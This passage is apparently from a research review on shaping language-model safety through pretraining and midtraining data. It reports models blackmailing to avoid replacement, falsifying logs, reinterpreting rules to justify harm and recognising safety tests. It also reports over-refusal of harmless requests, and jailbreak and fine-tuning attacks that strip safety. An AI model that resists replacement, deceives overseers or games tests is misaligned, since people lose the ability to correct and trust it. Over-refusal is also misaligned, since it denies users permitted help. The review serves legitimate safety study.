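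Maini and colleagues also tried adding tags only during instruction tuning, which gave an attack success rate of about 30 per cent. They conclude that tags have to be in the pretraining data. But that model had ordinary pretraining, while the model with the 8 per cent rate was pretrained with rewritten text, refusals and moral lessons as well as tags, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of introducing tags earlier. They also credit the moral lessons with the largest gain, although by their figures the lessons lowered the rate by 5.1 points and refusals lowered it by 8.5.

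Training only on the safest text made the model worse, which fits the suggestion that a model has to see harmful text to recognise a harmful request. The difference is only five points, and there were no repeated pretraining runs to show how much such results vary. But Sam and colleagues also found that training only on safe text produced the least safe base model under ordinary decoding.

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports nearly the opposite for social bias. In very small models, deleting all toxic sentences reduced bias significantly and slightly harmed performance, while rewriting them reduced bias only a little. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences did not reduce bias as much, so the smaller dataset alone does not explain the effect. The two findings are compatible, because a model may produce fewer stereotypes after seeing fewer of them and still be worse at recognising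 a harmful request.

### Ability and over-refusal

Changing the training text had almost no effect on average scores across nine benchmarks. The model trained on raw text scored 42.8 per cent, the one trained on the safest text 42.7, and the one trained with rewriting, refusals and moral education 42.9. But some of these tests are too difficult for models of this size to show a loss. All the models scored between 27 and 29 per cent on MMLU, where guessing gives 25, and about 20 per cent on a five-option test of common sense, where guessing gives 20. On TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, the score fell from 35.2 to 33.3, as one might expect if rewriting loses details. The comparison also leaves out the model with tags and SafeBeam. The published claim of greater safety "with no performance degradation" therefore combines the safety results of one system with the benchmark scores of another.

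Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, confirmed that SafeLM keeps most of its safety after fine-tuning on mathematics, but they also found it much less capable than a model built from SmolLM2. After the same post-training, SafeLM averaged 27.4 per cent on three benchmarks, compared with 48.2 for the SmolLM2 model. The gap is more likely to come from SmolLM2's pretraining on about 11 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as SafeLM had, than from safety pretraining, to which they attribute it. Maini and colleagues made a fairer comparison on the same benchmarks before post-training, where a model pretrained on raw text averaged 17.7 per cent and one pretrained with all the changes to the text averaged 17.8.

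Shang and colleagues then used SafeLM to teach the SmolLM2 model. SmolLM2 wrote answers to prompts from the safety corpus, and the training moved its predictions at each token closer to SafeLM's. When they later fine-tuned this model on mathematics, its attack success rate rose by 5.0 points, compared with 11.6 for a SmolLM2 model with only ordinary safety post-training. A model with ordinary pretraining can therefore gain some of the durability afterwards, which weakens the argument that every developer has to change the pretraining corpus.

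*Safety Pretraining* is inconsistent about over-refusal, which it measures with 300 harmless requests that sound harmful. Its introduction acknowledges "modest impacts on helpfulness via over-refusal" and refers the reader to the results. The results section reports no apparent loss of helpfulness, and a caption there describes helpfulness as maintained or improved.

In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues found that SafeLM complied with 88.7 per cent of everyday requests, compared with 93.7 per cent for their own baseline. It declined, for example, to write a Shakespearean itinerary for a trip to Japan and to help with an advertisement for nappies. On a test of following precise instructions, SafeLM scored 13 per cent and the baseline 27 per cent, though the two models had different instruction data, which probably explains part of the gap. Over-refusal is a real drawback, but it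 doesn't make SafeLM useless, since the judge preferred its answers more often than the baseline's overall.

### When to start

Sam and colleagues used the same safety package to compare starting times. The table shows which starting time, measured as a share of the 600 billion training tokens, gave the lowest attack success rate.

| Test | Ordinary decoding | SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% or 60% | 0% |
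| After instruction tuning | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After fine-tuning on mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Search for wording that elicits compliance | Little difference | 20% or 60% |

SafeBeam depends on a reliable link between the tag and unsafe text, and an early start gives the model more examples to learn it from. In support of this, a simple classifier that read the network's last layer distinguished safe from unsafe text best when the tags had been there from the beginning. Sam and colleagues suggest that, with ordinary decoding, a model may learn more robust safety once it has a stable grasp of language, but they have not tested this. The last row of the table shows that an early start is not always best, even with SafeBeam.

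Introducing the rewritten text early did not reduce the models' ability. Average scores on seven benchmarks were 37.2 per cent when it was introduced at the start of pretraining, 36.7 per cent when it was introduced 20 per cent of the way through, 35.6 per cent at 60 per cent of the way through, and 36.1 per cent with safe text throughout. Much of the difference comes from TriviaQA, where the scores were 12.7, 10.0, 5.8 and 6.0 in the same order. Models trained on more of the rewritten text answered more of its factual questions correctly, probably because the safe-only corpus left out the documents that contained the answers.

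Models that started earlier also had more safety material in total. Sam and colleagues reply that more material did not consistently make models safer, so timing must matter too. This is reasonable, but they appear to have trained each version only once, with each run taking 32 high-end GPUs six or seven days. Their error bars reflect repeated sampling of answers from the same model. Without repeated training runs, the evidence for starting at 20 per cent instead of 0 is suggestive at best.

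### The benefit of some toxic text

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and deliberately added toxic text. They trained models with about a billion parameters, using the Olmo-1B design, on roughly 20 billion tokens of filtered web text plus posts from 4chan. They kept the amount of clean text constant while varying the 4chan share from 0 to 25 per cent of the corpus, and trained each version twice.

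Their reasoning concerns how networks represent concepts. A network often represents a concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of its internal vectors. When there are more features than dimensions, the directions have to overlap. The entanglement of feature i is its largest overlap with any other feature:

$$E_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

where each v is a direction of length 1. If the overlap between toxicity and some harmless feature is 0.8, shifting a vector by 10 units along the toxicity direction also shifts it by 8 along the harmless one. Suppressing toxicity then damages unrelated abilities.

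With N features in M dimensions, the highest entanglement is at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{N-M}{(N-1)M}}$$

Li, Chen and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent 12 patterns in 4 dimensions, where this limit is 0.43. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and became less entangled as they became more common. By analogy, a corpus with almost no toxic text might leave a model with a poorly separated concept of toxicity. The evidence from the larger models is consistent with this but modest. After training with 4chan text, classifiers applied to individual parts of the network detected toxicity about one percentage point more accurately on average. Accuracy improved more for a few parts, which matter most for the next step.

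To reduce toxicity, the researchers used steering, which shifts the network's internal vectors away from the toxicity direction as the network generates text. The table compares the clean model with the one trained on 10 per cent 4chan text. It shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, and the loss on ordinary text, which measures any decline in general ability.

| 4chan share | Steering | Toxicity, ToxiGen | Toxicity, Real Toxicity Prompts | Loss |
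|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 0% | Weak | 36.30 | 24.83 | 2.63 |
| 0% | Strong | 19.82 | 13.33 | 2.88 |
| 10% | None | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| 10% | Weak | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| 10% | Medium | 8.19 | 14.28 | 2.85 |
| 10% | Strong | 2.63 | 7.11 | 3.23 |

Without steering, the 4chan model is clearly more toxic than the clean model. With weak steering, it is less toxic than the clean model at almost the same loss. The advantage is less clear at higher strengths. Medium steering of the 4chan model raises loss about as much as strong steering of the clean one, and it does much better on ToxiGen but slightly worse on Real Toxicity Prompts. The lowest toxicity scores come with a severe increase in loss, to 3.23.

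With steering, toxicity was lowest at about 10 per cent 4chan text and rose beyond that, though it stayed below the clean model's. Li, Chen and colleagues warn that the best share will differ for other models and has to be found by experiment. The 10 per cent model was also less toxic after preference tuning, scoring 27.5 on ToxiGen against the clean model's 38.9, but after supervised fine-tuning the difference was less than two points. General ability hardly changed, with MMLU scores between 31.2 and 32.8 per cent.

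The result depends on someone applying the correction, so a person who downloads the weights and leaves it out will have the more toxic model. A well-separated toxicity direction could also make a model easier to steer towards toxicity. Because 4chan differs from ordinary web text in slang and subject matter as well as toxicity, the experiment cannot show that a smaller amount of carefully chosen toxic text would work as well.

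### Safety Reflection Pretraining

The tags in SafeLM can come before or after the unsafe words they refer to, and they have little effect without SafeBeam. Safety Reflection Pretraining, introduced by Li, Tang and colleagues in June 2026, instead places a short judgement after each segment of up to about 100 words. A safety classifier with 0.6 billion parameters judges each segment "Safe" or "Unsafe", and adds a category, such as violence, to unsafe judgements. After an unsafe segment, the software also inserts an end-of-text token. The model thus learns to stop after writing something unsafe, and it can do this with ordinary decoding.

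They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens of educational web text with these reflections, then fine-tuned it on instructions whose answers also contained reflections. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests, depending on where the reflections appeared. The attacker either wrote the opening of the model's answer or used a search algorithm to find effective wording.

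| Reflections in | Attacker writes the opening | Search attack (AdvBench requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 64.24% | 35.70% |
| Pretraining only | 65.45% | 60.15% |
| Post-training only | 17.68% | 7.41% |
| Both stages | 7.47% | 1.56% |

SafeLM scored 60.91 and 23.55 per cent on the same attacks. Most of the improvement comes from post-training. Reflections in pretraining do not help on their own, but combined with post-training they more than halve the score that remains after post-training alone. Models with reflections in both stages also recognised 91 per cent of unsafe answers, compared with 80 per cent for models with reflections only in post-training. This advantage held in models from 135 million to 4 billion parameters. But models with reflections only in post-training improved rapidly with size, so adding reflections to pretraining may help less at the frontier.

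The model's average score on six benchmarks was only a little lower than the baseline's, at 46.8 per cent compared with 47.6, and it was slightly more willing to answer harmless requests. Labelling can take a lot of compute. For a variant that also added short hints about what comes next, processing 100 billion tokens took about 3,200 GPU-hours, while pretraining a model of this size on that much text takes about 830 at the speed Sam and colleagues report. The plain method needs only the small classifier and should take much less compute. The compute needed for labelling does not grow with the size of the model being trained.

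The method's resistance to fine-tuning depends on who controls the fine-tuning. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can mix about 30 of its own safety examples into the customer's data and make every answer begin with the marker that opens a reflection. With both measures, the attack success rate was 0 per cent after benign fine-tuning and 7 per cent after adversarial fine-tuning. Without them, the rates were 20.75 and 79.50 per cent. The method therefore offers little protection for open-weight models, because users can fine-tune them without these measures.

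### Compliance and dangerous knowledge

Each of these experiments compares models similar enough to show that the corpus can change both a model's propensity to comply with harmful requests and how well that propensity survives further training. The experiments provide little evidence about dangerous knowledge. Rewriting is supposed to preserve information, tags and reflections leave the original text in place, and Li, Chen and colleagues added toxic text. Filtering experiments such as *Deep Ignorance* aim to remove a model's ability to help with a weapon, but none of these projects tested whether a model had lost that ability. Sam and colleagues acknowledge that biological weapons and hacking would probably need additional measures.

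An attack success rate is a particularly poor measure of knowledge in models this small. In one attack that Li, Tang and colleagues present as successful, SafeLM explained that hacking into a government database would require the proper credentials, which is no help to a hacker. Their judge counted vague answers, and even a willingness to help, as compliance, which is sensible for measuring propensity but not knowledge.

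*Beyond Safe Data* tests small models on facts about an invented medical world. Forward training sentences go from a drug to its effect, and backward ones go from an effect to a drug that causes it. Only backward sentences about harmful effects count as dangerous, because a poisoner could use them to choose a drug. Li, Tang and colleagues removed all the dangerous sentences, trained a model on the rest, and then taught it to refuse questions about which drug causes a given harm. When they wrote the opening of its answer for it, the model still named a correct drug 30.6 per cent of the time, rising to 43.2 per cent after benign fine-tuning. It had learned from the permitted sentences which drugs cause which harms, and could reverse the relation. Rewriting the dangerous sentences as warnings gave higher rates, 43.0 and 62.0 per cent. Reflections lowered the rates to 7.6 and 2.2 per cent by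 making the model stop answering, but the facts were still in its training data.

Without reflections, only removing every sentence about a harmful effect brought both rates close to zero. This also lowered the score on legitimate questions from 73.5 to 53.9 per cent, which Li, Tang and colleagues describe as severe damage to the model's usefulness. But about a third of those questions asked about the side effects they had removed. A model that failed all of these and answered the others as well as before would have scored about 49 per cent. The drop therefore came almost entirely from losing the knowledge they meant to remove, which poisoners could misuse but doctors and patients also need.

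## Tests of training on documents about how AI systems act

Web corpora also contain a lot of text about AI, including science fiction, news stories and research papers on how AI systems might deceive people or resist being switched off. After pretraining, developers tell the model that it is an AI assistant. If it has learned from the corpus that AIs tend to scheme, it may act that way. The researcher Alex Turner called this self-fulfilling misalignment in a 2025 essay. A misaligned system pursues aims its developers did not intend, for example by lying to them or sabotaging their work.

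The idea follows from how a model predicts text. Let z be a kind of AI character, such as a loyal assistant or a schemer, s a situation and a an action. When a prompt introduces an AI, the model's prediction is roughly

$$P(a \mid s, \text{AI}) = \sum_z P(z \mid \text{AI})\, P(a \mid s, z)$$

Suppose a model's predictions treat 40 per cent of AIs as schemers, who would lie in a given situation 90 per cent of the time, and the rest as loyal assistants, who would lie 5 per cent of the time. The model then assigns a 39 per cent probability to a lie. If training on stories about better-behaved AIs reduces the share of schemers to 10 per cent, that probability falls to about 14 per cent. *Alignment Pretraining* calls this mixture of good and bad behaviour the model's alignment prior. Alignment pretraining tries to improve the prior by choosing what text the model is pretrained on, and alignment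 midtraining does the same in midtraining. Post-training also changes the prior, so the lasting effect of these methods depends on how much of the earlier prior survives, especially in situations that post-training did not cover.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports some support for the idea in Anthropic's Claude models. In one test, a model working as an agent had the opportunity to sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. The researchers think the model treats such a prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on what it learned about AIs in pretraining. But the test does not show that the pretraining corpus caused the misbehavior. Anthropic's safety training was for a character called Claude, so a different name might weaken its effect whatever the corpus contained.

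### A controlled test

In January 2026, *Alignment Pretraining* reported the first controlled test of the hypothesis. The researchers compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each pretrained on about 500 billion tokens and midtrained on 50 billion. One was trained on an ordinary corpus. Another was trained on a version filtered with a blocklist, which removed documents containing terms such as "Skynet" or "OpenAI", or combinations such as "robot" and "dangerous". The filter removed about 9 per cent of the pretraining text, including harmless items such as a news report on the ethics of military AI. The last two models were trained on the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AIs behaved well for one model and badly for the other.

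The test consists of 4,174 questions that describe a situation and offer two actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the AI designing it. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from AI safety articles, podcasts and a textbook. For each of the 2,671 questions from articles and podcasts, other models wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation chose the good action, and about as many in which it chose the bad one. The documents included research papers, news articles and film plots, and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative. SafeLM's moral-education articles were instead about declining harmful requests from users. The researchers had no documents written for the 1,503 textbook questions, so that they could test whether the effect carried over to questions the documents didn't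 cover.

They also trained versions in which the synthetic documents appeared only in midtraining or only in a further billion tokens of training at the end. The table shows how often each model chose the bad action on the questions from articles and podcasts, and its average score on seven ability tests after post-training.

| Change to the corpus | When | Bad choices, base model | Bad choices, after post-training | Ability |
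|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 44.7% | 34.9% | 49% |
| AI text removed | Throughout | 30.9% | 30.8% | 48% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | Throughout | 50.8% | 26.9% | 46% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | Midtraining | 67.2% | 44.6% | 48% |
| Badly behaved AIs added | At the end | 73.5% | 45.7% | 49% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | Throughout | 9.2% | 13.2% | 45% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | Midtraining | 6.0% | 24.2% | 47% |
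| Well-behaved AIs added | At the end | 0.9% | 15.2% | 47% |

Documents about well-behaved AIs had a large effect, which extended to the textbook questions, where the base model's bad choices fell from 40 to 6 per cent. The evidence that ordinary web text makes models worse is less convincing. A model that guessed would choose the bad action half the time, and so would one that always picked the first option, because the researchers presented the options in both orders. The model trained on the ordinary corpus had the strongest bias towards one position, so its 44.7 per cent rate of bad choices may partly reflect trouble with the question format rather than what it learned about AIs. The same applies to the 50.8 per cent rate for the model whose training included documents about badly behaved AIs throughout, which did no worse than the ordinary model on the textbook questions. The rates of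 67 and 74 per cent when such documents were added late in training are much stronger evidence that a model can learn bad behaviour from documents that describe it.

All the models then went through the same post-training, with about two million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterwards, removing AI text made little difference. The model with bad examples throughout did better than the ordinary one, contrary to the hypothesis. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct later, as Li, Chen and colleagues found with toxic text. But bad examples that came late still did harm after post-training. Good examples helped whenever they came, although each of these models became somewhat worse during post-training. The safety examples used in post-training mostly dealt with misuse by users, not deception or power-seeking by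 the AI.

Adding good examples at the very end of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. This late insertion needs only about 500 million tokens of synthetic text, about a tenth of the amount used throughout training, and a developer can apply it to a finished base model. Adding the examples during midtraining did worse than either, and nobody has explained why. The researchers trained each version only once, at a cost of about $35,000 for a complete run, so chance may have affected the results.

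Ordinary training can also produce a low rate of bad choices on this test. Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters, which was trained without these documents, made the bad choice 15.2 per cent of the time, about as often as the best late-insertion model. It scored 66 per cent on the ability tests, far above the models in the experiment.

*Alignment Pretraining* describes a loss of two to four points in average ability as minimal, but scores on some tests fell further. With good examples throughout, scores fell from 85 to 74 per cent on easy science questions and from 66 to 55 on a test of physical common sense, where guessing gives 50. Inserting them late kept the science score within two points but lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 53 to 47. Because these are single runs, it is unclear how much of this is noise.

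After benign fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code, all four models kept roughly the rates they had after post-training. An earlier draft reported that ordinary models quickly returned to the rates of their base models, but the researchers withdrew that claim when the effect disappeared with more data. They also fine-tuned the models on subtly harmful medical, financial or sports advice, which can make a model misbehave on unrelated subjects. All four models misbehaved in this way, and good examples in pretraining did not consistently protect against it.

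### The same documents in a reasoning model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the same documents on a stronger model and with more realistic tasks. OpenAI started with a base model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model it released in 2025. It trained one copy further on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs (roughly 340 million tokens) and another on the same number about badly behaved AIs, while a third skipped this stage. All three then had reasoning training, which combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and question answering. OpenAI left out safety training because it might have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the documents.

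On the two-option questions from *Alignment Pretraining*, the three models ranked in the expected order. But all three scored far better than the smaller models had, and their scores were closer together, particularly on the textbook questions.

The order did not hold in seven chat-based tests. On five, the models trained on good and bad examples scored similarly. The model trained on good examples did better in a scenario where it could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and the model trained on bad examples did better on a benchmark of concern for people's long-term well-being. In the agentic tests, where a model might secretly break rules or cheat on impossible coding tasks, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly. The model trained on good examples was the least likely to falsify logs but did worst at honestly checking long documents.

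On every chat test, both models with extra documents did at least as well as the one without. OpenAI has no firm explanation for these results. One possibility is that training on documents about AI misconduct, whether the AI gives in to temptation or resists it, makes the subject more salient, so that the model learns good behaviour more efficiently in reinforcement learning. A simpler explanation is that 340 million extra tokens on any subject would have helped. The experiment cannot rule this out because the third model had no extra text. A fairer control would have had the same amount of ordinary text.

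OpenAI also suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, that fictional scenarios may be the wrong kind of document, or that the effect might last longer if the documents were added earlier. Reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents. Scores on all the chat tests except blackmail improved as it went on, even though none of the training tasks was about safety.

### Documents that explain the rules

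Some developers publish a document that sets out how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. Developers usually train a model on examples of the desired behaviour, but a set of examples may be consistent with several different motives. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, first train the model on synthetic documents that discuss the rules and the reasons for them, and then on examples.

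In their simplest experiment, they first trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on documents explaining an assistant's taste in cheese, such as a preference for cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other's attributed them to a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations in which the assistant expressed the preferences. Afterward, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

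In a more serious test, the model acts as a company's e-mail agent. It discovers that it may be replaced and could prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. Li, Wichers and colleagues wrote a specification on self-preservation for this test. It explains, for example, how fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. The table shows how often two open models from the Chinese company Alibaba took a harmful action.

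| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| No training on the specification | 68% | 54% |
| Examples with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then examples | 5% | 7% |

The examples were short conversations, so the test differs from them considerably in form, but not much in subject, because the specification deals with the same temptation the test presents. The advantage also depends on how much fine-tuning follows. With up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero without the documents. Li, Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that the method might add little when a developer uses a lot of reasoning training.

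Explanations of rules seem to help partly by preventing motivated misreading. After training on a bare list of rules, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety rules to justify harm in 20 per cent of cases. Adding the reasons behind each rule reduced this to 2 per cent, while adding more detailed rules instead, for the same total length, reduced it to 12 per cent.

Kutasov and colleagues trained Anthropic's models on similar documents. Some discussed Claude's constitution, and others were stories about AIs that followed it. The best version reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not about blackmail. Many stories showed an AI staying calm in an awkward conversation or setting reasonable limits, and narrated its thoughts. Adding about 12,000 stories of this kind reduced misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

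*Alignment Pretraining* had much less success with fiction. Its researchers rewrote public-domain novels such as *Huckleberry Finn* to give the hero a kind AI companion, but this helped far less than documents about specific dilemmas. They suspect that too much of a novel is plot and scenery, or that a small model cannot apply lessons from everyday stories to high-stakes decisions. Either explanation could account for the difference in results, since Anthropic's models are more capable and its stories focus on the AI's reasons.

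Kutasov and colleagues then trained versions of a smaller Claude model further with reinforcement learning. Those already trained on the constitutional documents started with an advantage and kept it. However, the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged. The researchers do not expect training on the documents to stop a model from learning to cheat if its later training rewards cheating.

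The largest public test of this kind is by Cho and colleagues (2026), who used an Nvidia base model with 120 billion parameters. They wrote documents about 40 values from Anthropic's constitution and mixed them evenly with ordinary text in midtraining. The control was trained only on ordinary text. The models trained on the constitutional documents blackmailed less often than the control, by 18.5 percentage points after midtraining, 18.7 after supervised fine-tuning and 17.5 after benign fine-tuning on school mathematics. They also did better on safety questions at all three stages, with no measurable loss on four ability tests.

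In tests under pressure right after midtraining, the models trained on constitutional documents were better at sticking to a good answer when the user pushed back, resolving conflicts between values, and behaving the same way whether or not the prompt said someone was watching. These differences disappeared after supervised fine-tuning. Neither the order of the documents nor explicit reasoning in them made much difference. Cho and colleagues did not test whether the same content would have worked equally well in post-training, and they used no reinforcement learning.

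### A small amount of contrary training

In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (September 2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues looked for conditions under which the method fails. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. The clerk either follows a charter, which favours qualified crews that have had the least work and never mentions price, or chooses the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model from Z.AI with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens about one of these two kinds of clerk. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 assignments in which both kinds of clerk would choose the same crew.

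When the motives later conflicted, the model trained on charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the one trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. As in the cheese experiment, the documents determined what each model learned from identical examples.

Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 per cent, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. Adherence to the charter fell from 90 to 13 per cent, and choice of the cheapest crew fell from 92 to 46 per cent. In conversation, the charter-trained model recited and endorsed the charter as readily as before, so a developer who only asked it about its values would not have noticed the change.

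The result is less surprising than the figure of 2 per cent suggests, because the other 98 per cent of the examples fitted both motives equally well. After the replacement, choosing the cheapest crew explained every example and following the charter no longer did, so a model that learns well from its data would be expected to switch. Real post-training data is likely to contain mistakes in several directions. Baines and colleagues also tried a mixture with 10 per cent of examples favouring each side, and both motives still weakened.

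Repeating the e-mail agent experiment produced a similar but smaller effect. With 2 per cent of the fine-tuning examples reversed, misbehaviour by Qwen2.5-32B rose from 6 to 31 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for a model not trained on the documents. With 20 per cent reversed, it reached 67 per cent, the level before any training on the specification. Misbehaviour by Qwen3-32B returned to its original level only when 80 per cent of the examples were reversed.

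Their repetition of the cheese experiment separates two ways in which documents might work. Documents that praise American things may make a model more pro-American by themselves. The more interesting claim is that they change what the model learns from the examples. If T measures how strongly a model holds a value, the effect of this second kind is

$$\Delta = \left[T(\text{both}) - T(\text{examples only})\right] - \left[T(\text{documents only}) - T(\text{neither})\right]$$

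An approximate replication tested six open models on two values. Δ was clearly positive in six of the twelve cases, marginally positive in one, and indistinguishable from zero in five. For Llama, it was 0.16 for pro-American values and −0.04 for affordability. The replication was only approximate because some of the original data was unavailable. Each model also had only a single training run.

Developers also hope that documents will teach behaviour that fine-tuning examples don't cover. To test this, Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of the fine-tuning examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed these two rules 53 per cent of the time when it was trained on charter documents, and 19 per cent of the time when it wasn't. The gain shrank when the documents described the two rules but contained no worked examples of them. In another experiment, the team taught models an invented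 programming language. Fine-tuning GLM-4.5-Air on some of the language's rules reduced its use of the others from 75 to 50 per cent.

### Why the results differ

One possible reason for OpenAI's weaker results is that its documents described what AIs did in particular scenarios, while those used by Anthropic's researchers explained general principles. But no one has compared the two kinds in the same model with the same later training. The evidence on explanations is also mixed. They helped in experiments by Li, Wichers and colleagues, but adding reasoning made little difference in experiments by Cho and colleagues.

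The timing of the added documents is a poor explanation for the different results. OpenAI added its documents after pretraining, but so did Anthropic's researchers and Cho and colleagues, who found lasting benefits. In the controlled test, good examples added at the very end worked nearly as well as good examples throughout.

Later training probably matters more. The benefits lasted when later training was ordinary fine-tuning or rewarded good behaviour, but mostly disappeared in OpenAI's experiment, where it consisted of reasoning tasks. Baines and colleagues compared two training methods directly on another open model. Charter documents raised adherence to the charter by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning, but by only 8 after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. When the researchers let the model reason first, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word and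 then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

Even harmless fine-tuning can remove a weak effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that associated AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77 per cent on a test of such compassion, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on question-and-answer pairs. The documents contained far more text than the answers used for the other model, so the comparison is weak evidence about which format is better. After 5,000 unrelated fine-tuning examples, the advantage was gone. The documents contained only about 5 million tokens. In *Alignment Pretraining*, by contrast, 500 million tokens at the end of base training left a clear effect after about 4 billion tokens of fine-tuning. The amount of text may account for some of the disagreement.

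How closely the test resembles the documents also seems to matter. In OpenAI's results, the effect was clear on questions about the same scenarios, smaller on the textbook questions, inconsistent in chat and absent on average in agentic tasks. Resemblance is hard to define, however. Similarity of subject cannot be the only factor, because Anthropic's stories reduced blackmail without mentioning it. Kutasov and colleagues say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations that their tests do not cover. They also write that their methods, which include fine-tuning on conversations and more varied reinforcement learning, are not enough on their own to align a model.

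The experiments support a limited use of these documents. They help a model learn the intended lesson from post-training that is consistent with them, but they are unreliable when post-training rewards other behavior.

### Learning to recognise a test

A model that has read thousands of accounts of AI safety tests may become better at recognising one. It could then behave well because a situation looks like a test, and behave differently in ordinary use. Some of the documents make tests easier to recognise. For example, one that OpenAI used describes a controlled study in which an AI has to decide whether to report a security flaw. OpenAI acknowledges that such training might make models more aware of tests rather than better behaved, and might make their written reasoning less useful for monitoring, but it did not measure either effect.

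The results do not show whether the models were recognising tests. Scores improved most on the two-option questions, which are the most artificial but also the closest to the training documents, so either test recognition or a failure to generalise could explain the pattern. A better experiment would vary how realistic a situation looks while keeping the temptation the same.

In a post-training experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of scenarios much like their tests, in which the assistant behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour on the tests from 22 to 15 per cent, and to about 3 per cent when the assistant's answers also gave ethical reasons. But the training did not improve results on separate audits of the model's behaviour. They consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without doing much to reduce it. Anthropic used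 scenarios of this kind to train Claude Sonnet 4.5. That model almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

Training on about 3 million tokens of conversations in which the user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice worked as well on the tests as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests. It also improved audit results. The models had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data could not have included it. This makes it less likely that recognition of the scenario explains the results, but does not exclude it, because a capable model may detect that a situation is artificial without having seen it before.

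## Scaling studies of filtering out dangerous subjects

Filtering a dangerous subject, such as nerve agents, out of pretraining data is meant to limit a model's dangerous capabilities rather than its propensity to use them. How well this works depends on how accurately software can separate dangerous text from the rest, and on how the effect of filtering changes as models grow.

### Building a filter

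A developer first collects examples labelled harmful or harmless and trains a classifier on them. The classifier is usually small because it has to process the whole corpus. It gives each document a score between 0 and 1, and the developer deletes every document that scores above a chosen threshold. A step that takes less compute can come before the classifier. In *Deep Ignorance*, a 2025 project by the non-profit research group EleutherAI, a search for listed terms cleared about 90 per cent of documents, and only those with two or more of the terms went on to the classifier. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the compute used for training, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, but it also removed many harmless documents.

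Two measures describe a filter's errors:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{harmful documents removed}}{\text{all documents removed}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{harmful documents removed}}{\text{all harmful documents}}$$

Suppose a corpus has a million documents, of which 2,000 are harmful. The same classifier might give these results at two thresholds:

| Threshold | Harmful removed | Harmless removed | Harmful left in | Precision | Recall |
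|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,200 | 300 | 800 | 80% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 1,900 | 7,600 | 100 | 20% | 95% |

The lower threshold removes 700 more harmful documents and 7,300 more harmless ones. Those harmless documents are less than 1 per cent of the corpus, but most of them will be in subjects such as ordinary virology and chemistry, which a classifier easily confuses with the dangerous material.

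Researchers often combine the two measures into one number, F1:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Here F1 is 0.69 at the higher threshold and 0.33 at the lower one, so a developer who maximised F1 would choose the higher threshold and leave eight times as much harmful text in the corpus. F1 also depends on how common harmful text is in the test set. If half the test documents were harmful, the lower threshold would score 0.97, because there would be far fewer harmless documents to flag by mistake. A classifier can therefore score very well in a test and still discard four harmless documents for every harmful one when it filters the corpus.

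### Anthropic's weapons filter

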